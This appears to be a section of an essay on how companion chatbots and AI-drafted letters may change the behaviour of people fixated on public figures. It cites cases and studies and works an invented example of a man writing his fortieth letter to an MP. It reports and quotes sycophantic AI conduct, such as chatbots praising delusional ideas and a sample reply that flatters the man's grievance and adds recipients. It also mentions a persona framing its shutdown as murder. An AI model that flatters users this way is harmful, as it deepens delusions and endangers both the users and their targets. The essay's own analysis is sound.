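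Hearing the truth plainly should help a clumsy suitor more than someone with erotomania, who may explain it away by saying that the singer has to hide her love. A deluded person needs treatment, though the model can at least avoid interpreting the singer's posts for him. Encouragement could harm both, even if it is as bland as the dating advice that Brett Dadig got from ChatGPT. If suitors who heard the truth plainly still approached as often as those who heard encouragement, missing hints was not their main problem.

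### When the companion replaces the public figure

Suppose a man has written to a television presenter for two years, mainly because he wants someone to talk to in the evenings, and she has never replied. If he starts using a companion model, which answers every message, he may write to her less and have less reason to wait outside the studio. This seems most likely if he has no delusion about her and the companion has a name and character of its own.

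If he makes the companion imitate the presenter, affectionate replies in her voice might instead lead him to expect a welcome at the studio, as many people at the palace gates expected one there. Even if he knows that the app is software, he could believe that the presenter is speaking through it. One of Jaswant Singh Chail's psychiatrists thought Chail had used Replika in a similar way, as a conduit to a spiritual being.

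Researchers could compare people's letters and visits to the public figure before and after they started using a companion model. If the companion replaces the public figure, letters and visits should fall as the person spends more time with it. If they rise instead, the companion is probably strengthening the original attachment.

Any benefit could disappear with the companion. A company can close an app, retire a model, ban an account or stop a persona from flirting, and a user may grieve any of these changes as they would a death. The man in the example might turn his attention back to the presenter, or, like Alex Taylor, he might blame the company's executives, who may be public figures themselves.

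That change would matter to a threat assessor. James and colleagues classify someone as seeking intimacy even if he is angry about rejection in an imagined relationship. A man who blames a company for taking his partner away has a grievance against a third party. A violent threat from him would therefore be a stronger warning of an approach than one from someone seeking intimacy.

Guldimann and colleagues list reliability among the things people want from a relationship, along with recognition, importance, solidarity, autonomy and boundaries. Companies could reduce the shock of a change by giving notice, letting users keep their conversations and preventing a persona from describing its removal as murder. If staff received no more threats after bans and closures than after an ordinary price rise, the danger of a new grievance would be smaller than Taylor's case suggests.

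### People who feel persecuted or chosen

A person who feels persecuted may threaten someone in what seems to be self-defence. James and colleagues found only four people whose threats had mainly this purpose, but three of them later approached their target. Four cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the most dangerous replies from a companion model would be those that name a person behind the persecution, make an attack seem imminent or present violence as the only way out.

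A study in *JAMA Psychiatry* found that ChatGPT often responds inappropriately to prompts that suggest psychosis (Psychiatric News, *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*, 2026). A safer reply would acknowledge the fear without offering a new explanation for it. The Zurich team gives people with paranoid personality disorder as much openness and choice as it responsibly can, for example by setting out the options and letting them decide, and a chatbot could do the same. If users became just as certain and frightened with a neutral model as with one that agreed with them, the illness would probably matter more than the replies.

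Software that looks for violent language would miss many people who think they are royal or have a mission to save the country, because they expect to be welcomed. For them, a companion model's praise and role play are the more likely dangers. In the logs of delusional conversations, chatbots often described users or their ideas as having grand significance, and the Danish student went to parliament after ChatGPT called his ideas groundbreaking.

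*You're Not Crazy*, a case report on a woman who developed delusions while using chatbots intensively, suggests that sycophancy, immersion and treating a chatbot as a deity may be warning signs. Her psychosis returned three months later, after she stopped her antipsychotic, restarted prescription stimulants and kept using chatbots heavily. Any of these could have contributed to the relapse.

A model can decline to call a user "Your Majesty" except in obvious fiction. It can also warn him that guards may be armed. Farnham counts fixated people's own safety among the London centre's core responsibilities, partly because some of them go to places where police carry guns. If people whose chatbots praised their mission contacted and visited no more public figures than people whose chatbots questioned it, the emphasis on praise would be misplaced.

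### People asking for help

Help seekers write to a public figure because they do not know where else to turn. James and colleagues call them "hapless, hopeless or helpless, rather than angry". They may be the group that benefits most from a chatbot, because it can identify the right office and help them fill in the form. It would make things worse if it told them that only a famous person can help, or falsely claimed to have alerted someone.

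Chatbots already refer people to official bodies. The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before, and attributed the increase partly to AI tools that suggested the office, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). A correct referral should lead help seekers to write fewer letters to the public figure. If they kept writing just as often after reaching the right service, they probably wanted something else, such as the figure's attention.

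A referral can also lead to a long wait. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about British government departments, takes an average of 67 days to begin assessing one, according to its *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025). If the chatbot had promised quick help, someone who was desperate but had no grievance could develop one during the wait.

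### Letters that no longer look disordered

Public bodies increasingly report that people use AI to write to them. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources linked a surge in demand to AI. Most involved chatbots that could cheaply produce sophisticated legal text. Some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025, and a few submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. Britain's parliamentary ombudsman and its counterparts in Scotland and Wales have noticed more AI-written complaints. In *The Slop Gap*, a post on a Labour-linked Substack, Davey (2026) argues that AI has also made it much easier to write to MPs.

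None of these findings is about fixated people. Schmitz and colleagues warn that AI could make vexatious litigants, who file large numbers of meritless claims, much more common. The time and cost of filing have kept them rare so far. Evidence from American courts suggests that newcomers account for much of the current growth.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases. The share brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterwards. In two categories of case, the study also compared complaints that looked AI-written with others filed in the same period.

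| Freely drafted complaints after ChatGPT's release | Looked AI-written | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Median legal citations per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| From someone not seen earlier in the sample | 79% | 70% |
| Dismissed, among cases that had ended | 61% | 54% |

The study inferred AI use from writing style, so it will have misclassified some complaints. Some apparent newcomers may also have sued elsewhere. Still, the figures don't suggest that serial litigants wrote most of the AI-assisted complaints. More letters from ordinary people would make a fixated person's letter harder to find, and staff could not dismiss the extra letters as nonsense. The parliamentary ombudsman wholly or partly upheld 75% of complaints in 2024–25.

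A letter polished by a chatbot could mislead the nurse and detective who assess it at the London centre. The chatbot could turn a chaotic letter into a clear demand, making its author look like a querulant. It could remove abusive language, which is one of the better signs that an aggrieved person will approach. It could also add misleading signs, such as the conditional threat "unless I hear from you within 14 days" in a harmless complaint about bins.

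Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) says AI-generated complaints may use very formal language, a rigid structure and repeated phrases. These features may help staff recognise chatbot use, but not judge whether the person is ill. The guidance also notes that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words, so staff should not treat its use as suspicious.

If people send more letters, staff have more chances to recognise that a writer is seriously ill. Suppose staff now recognise 80% of letters from seriously ill people, and chatbots reduce this to 40%. If each person sends two letters instead of one, and staff have an independent chance of recognising each, they would identify 64% of these writers (1 − 0.6²). With three letters, they would identify 78%. The chances would not be independent, because the same chatbot would probably hide the same signs each time,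 so the true figures would be lower.

Staff would have to rely more on what people claim and do. They could still recognise a claim to the throne in polished prose, and they could still see the number of recipients, the length of the campaign, and any telephone calls or visits. To test whether polishing hides illness, researchers could give experienced nurses each writer's own draft and the chatbot's version, without telling them which was which. If the nurses recognised illness equally well in both, the concern would be mistaken.

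### Help with a fortieth letter

Graham, another invented example, is a 61-year-old former bus driver who believes the pension office lost three years of his service. An ombudsman rejected his complaint in January. He has written to his MP 39 times in 14 months, and in March her office told him it could do nothing more. At two in the morning, he pastes his fortieth letter into a companion app and asks for help making it impossible to ignore. He mentions that his wife has gone to stay with her sister, that he is hardly sleeping and that one day the MP will have to look him in the eye.

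A flattering model might answer: "This is a brave and powerful letter. Her silence shows that she knows you're right. I've made it stronger and added three newspapers and the party leader. Shall I draft a follow-up for Monday?" Graham would probably send it that night and come back on Monday. The model would have given him four new recipients and a reason to read any further silence as proof that he's right. The MP may just be busy. One MP told PoliticsHome that she can have 400 outstanding emails at a time. If nobody replies to the letter, Graham may decide that he has to see the MP in person.

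A flat refusal might read: "I can't help with this. Repeated unwanted contact may be harassment." Graham would probably send his own draft or try another chatbot, and his next letter might complain about the refusal too. The refusal avoids adding recipients, and the MP's staff would see his own writing, which might tell them more about his state of mind. But he would still be awake and alone, and nobody would have asked what he meant about looking her in the eye.

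A reply on clinical lines would take more care:

"You've put 14 months into this, and it sounds as if you're losing sleep and time with your wife over it. I don't think another letter to your MP will change the decision, because her office has said it can't do any more. If you have payslips from the missing years, I can help you write one page asking the pension office whether it will look at them. If you don't, we could work out how to get copies. It's your decision. You also said your MP will have to look you in the eye. Are you planning to go and see her?"

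This reply recognises Graham's effort before disagreeing with him. Guldimann and colleagues say that people who feel understood can better tolerate later criticism or confrontation. Companion models are good at making people feel understood, but one that only flatters never goes on to tell them anything unwelcome. The reply also leaves Graham a choice and offers something to do other than write to the MP.

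Graham might well argue, and he might send the fortieth letter anyway. The most likely improvement is modest. He would look for the payslips the next day and put off the letter. If he returns with them, the model should respond promptly and help with the page. The Zurich specialists warn that people can learn that threats are the best way to get attention, so they try to reward constructive behaviour quickly. If people like Graham sent as many letters after this kind of reply as after flattery, the reply would have failed at its main purpose, even if it sounded kind.

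His answer to the last question determines what should happen next. If he wants to attend the MP's next advice session, the model can help him request an appointment, which is an ordinary thing for a constituent to do. If he says he has found her home address and is going there on Saturday, the model should tell him not to go and urge him to call his wife and see a doctor that day. Someone at the company should also read the conversation before Saturday.
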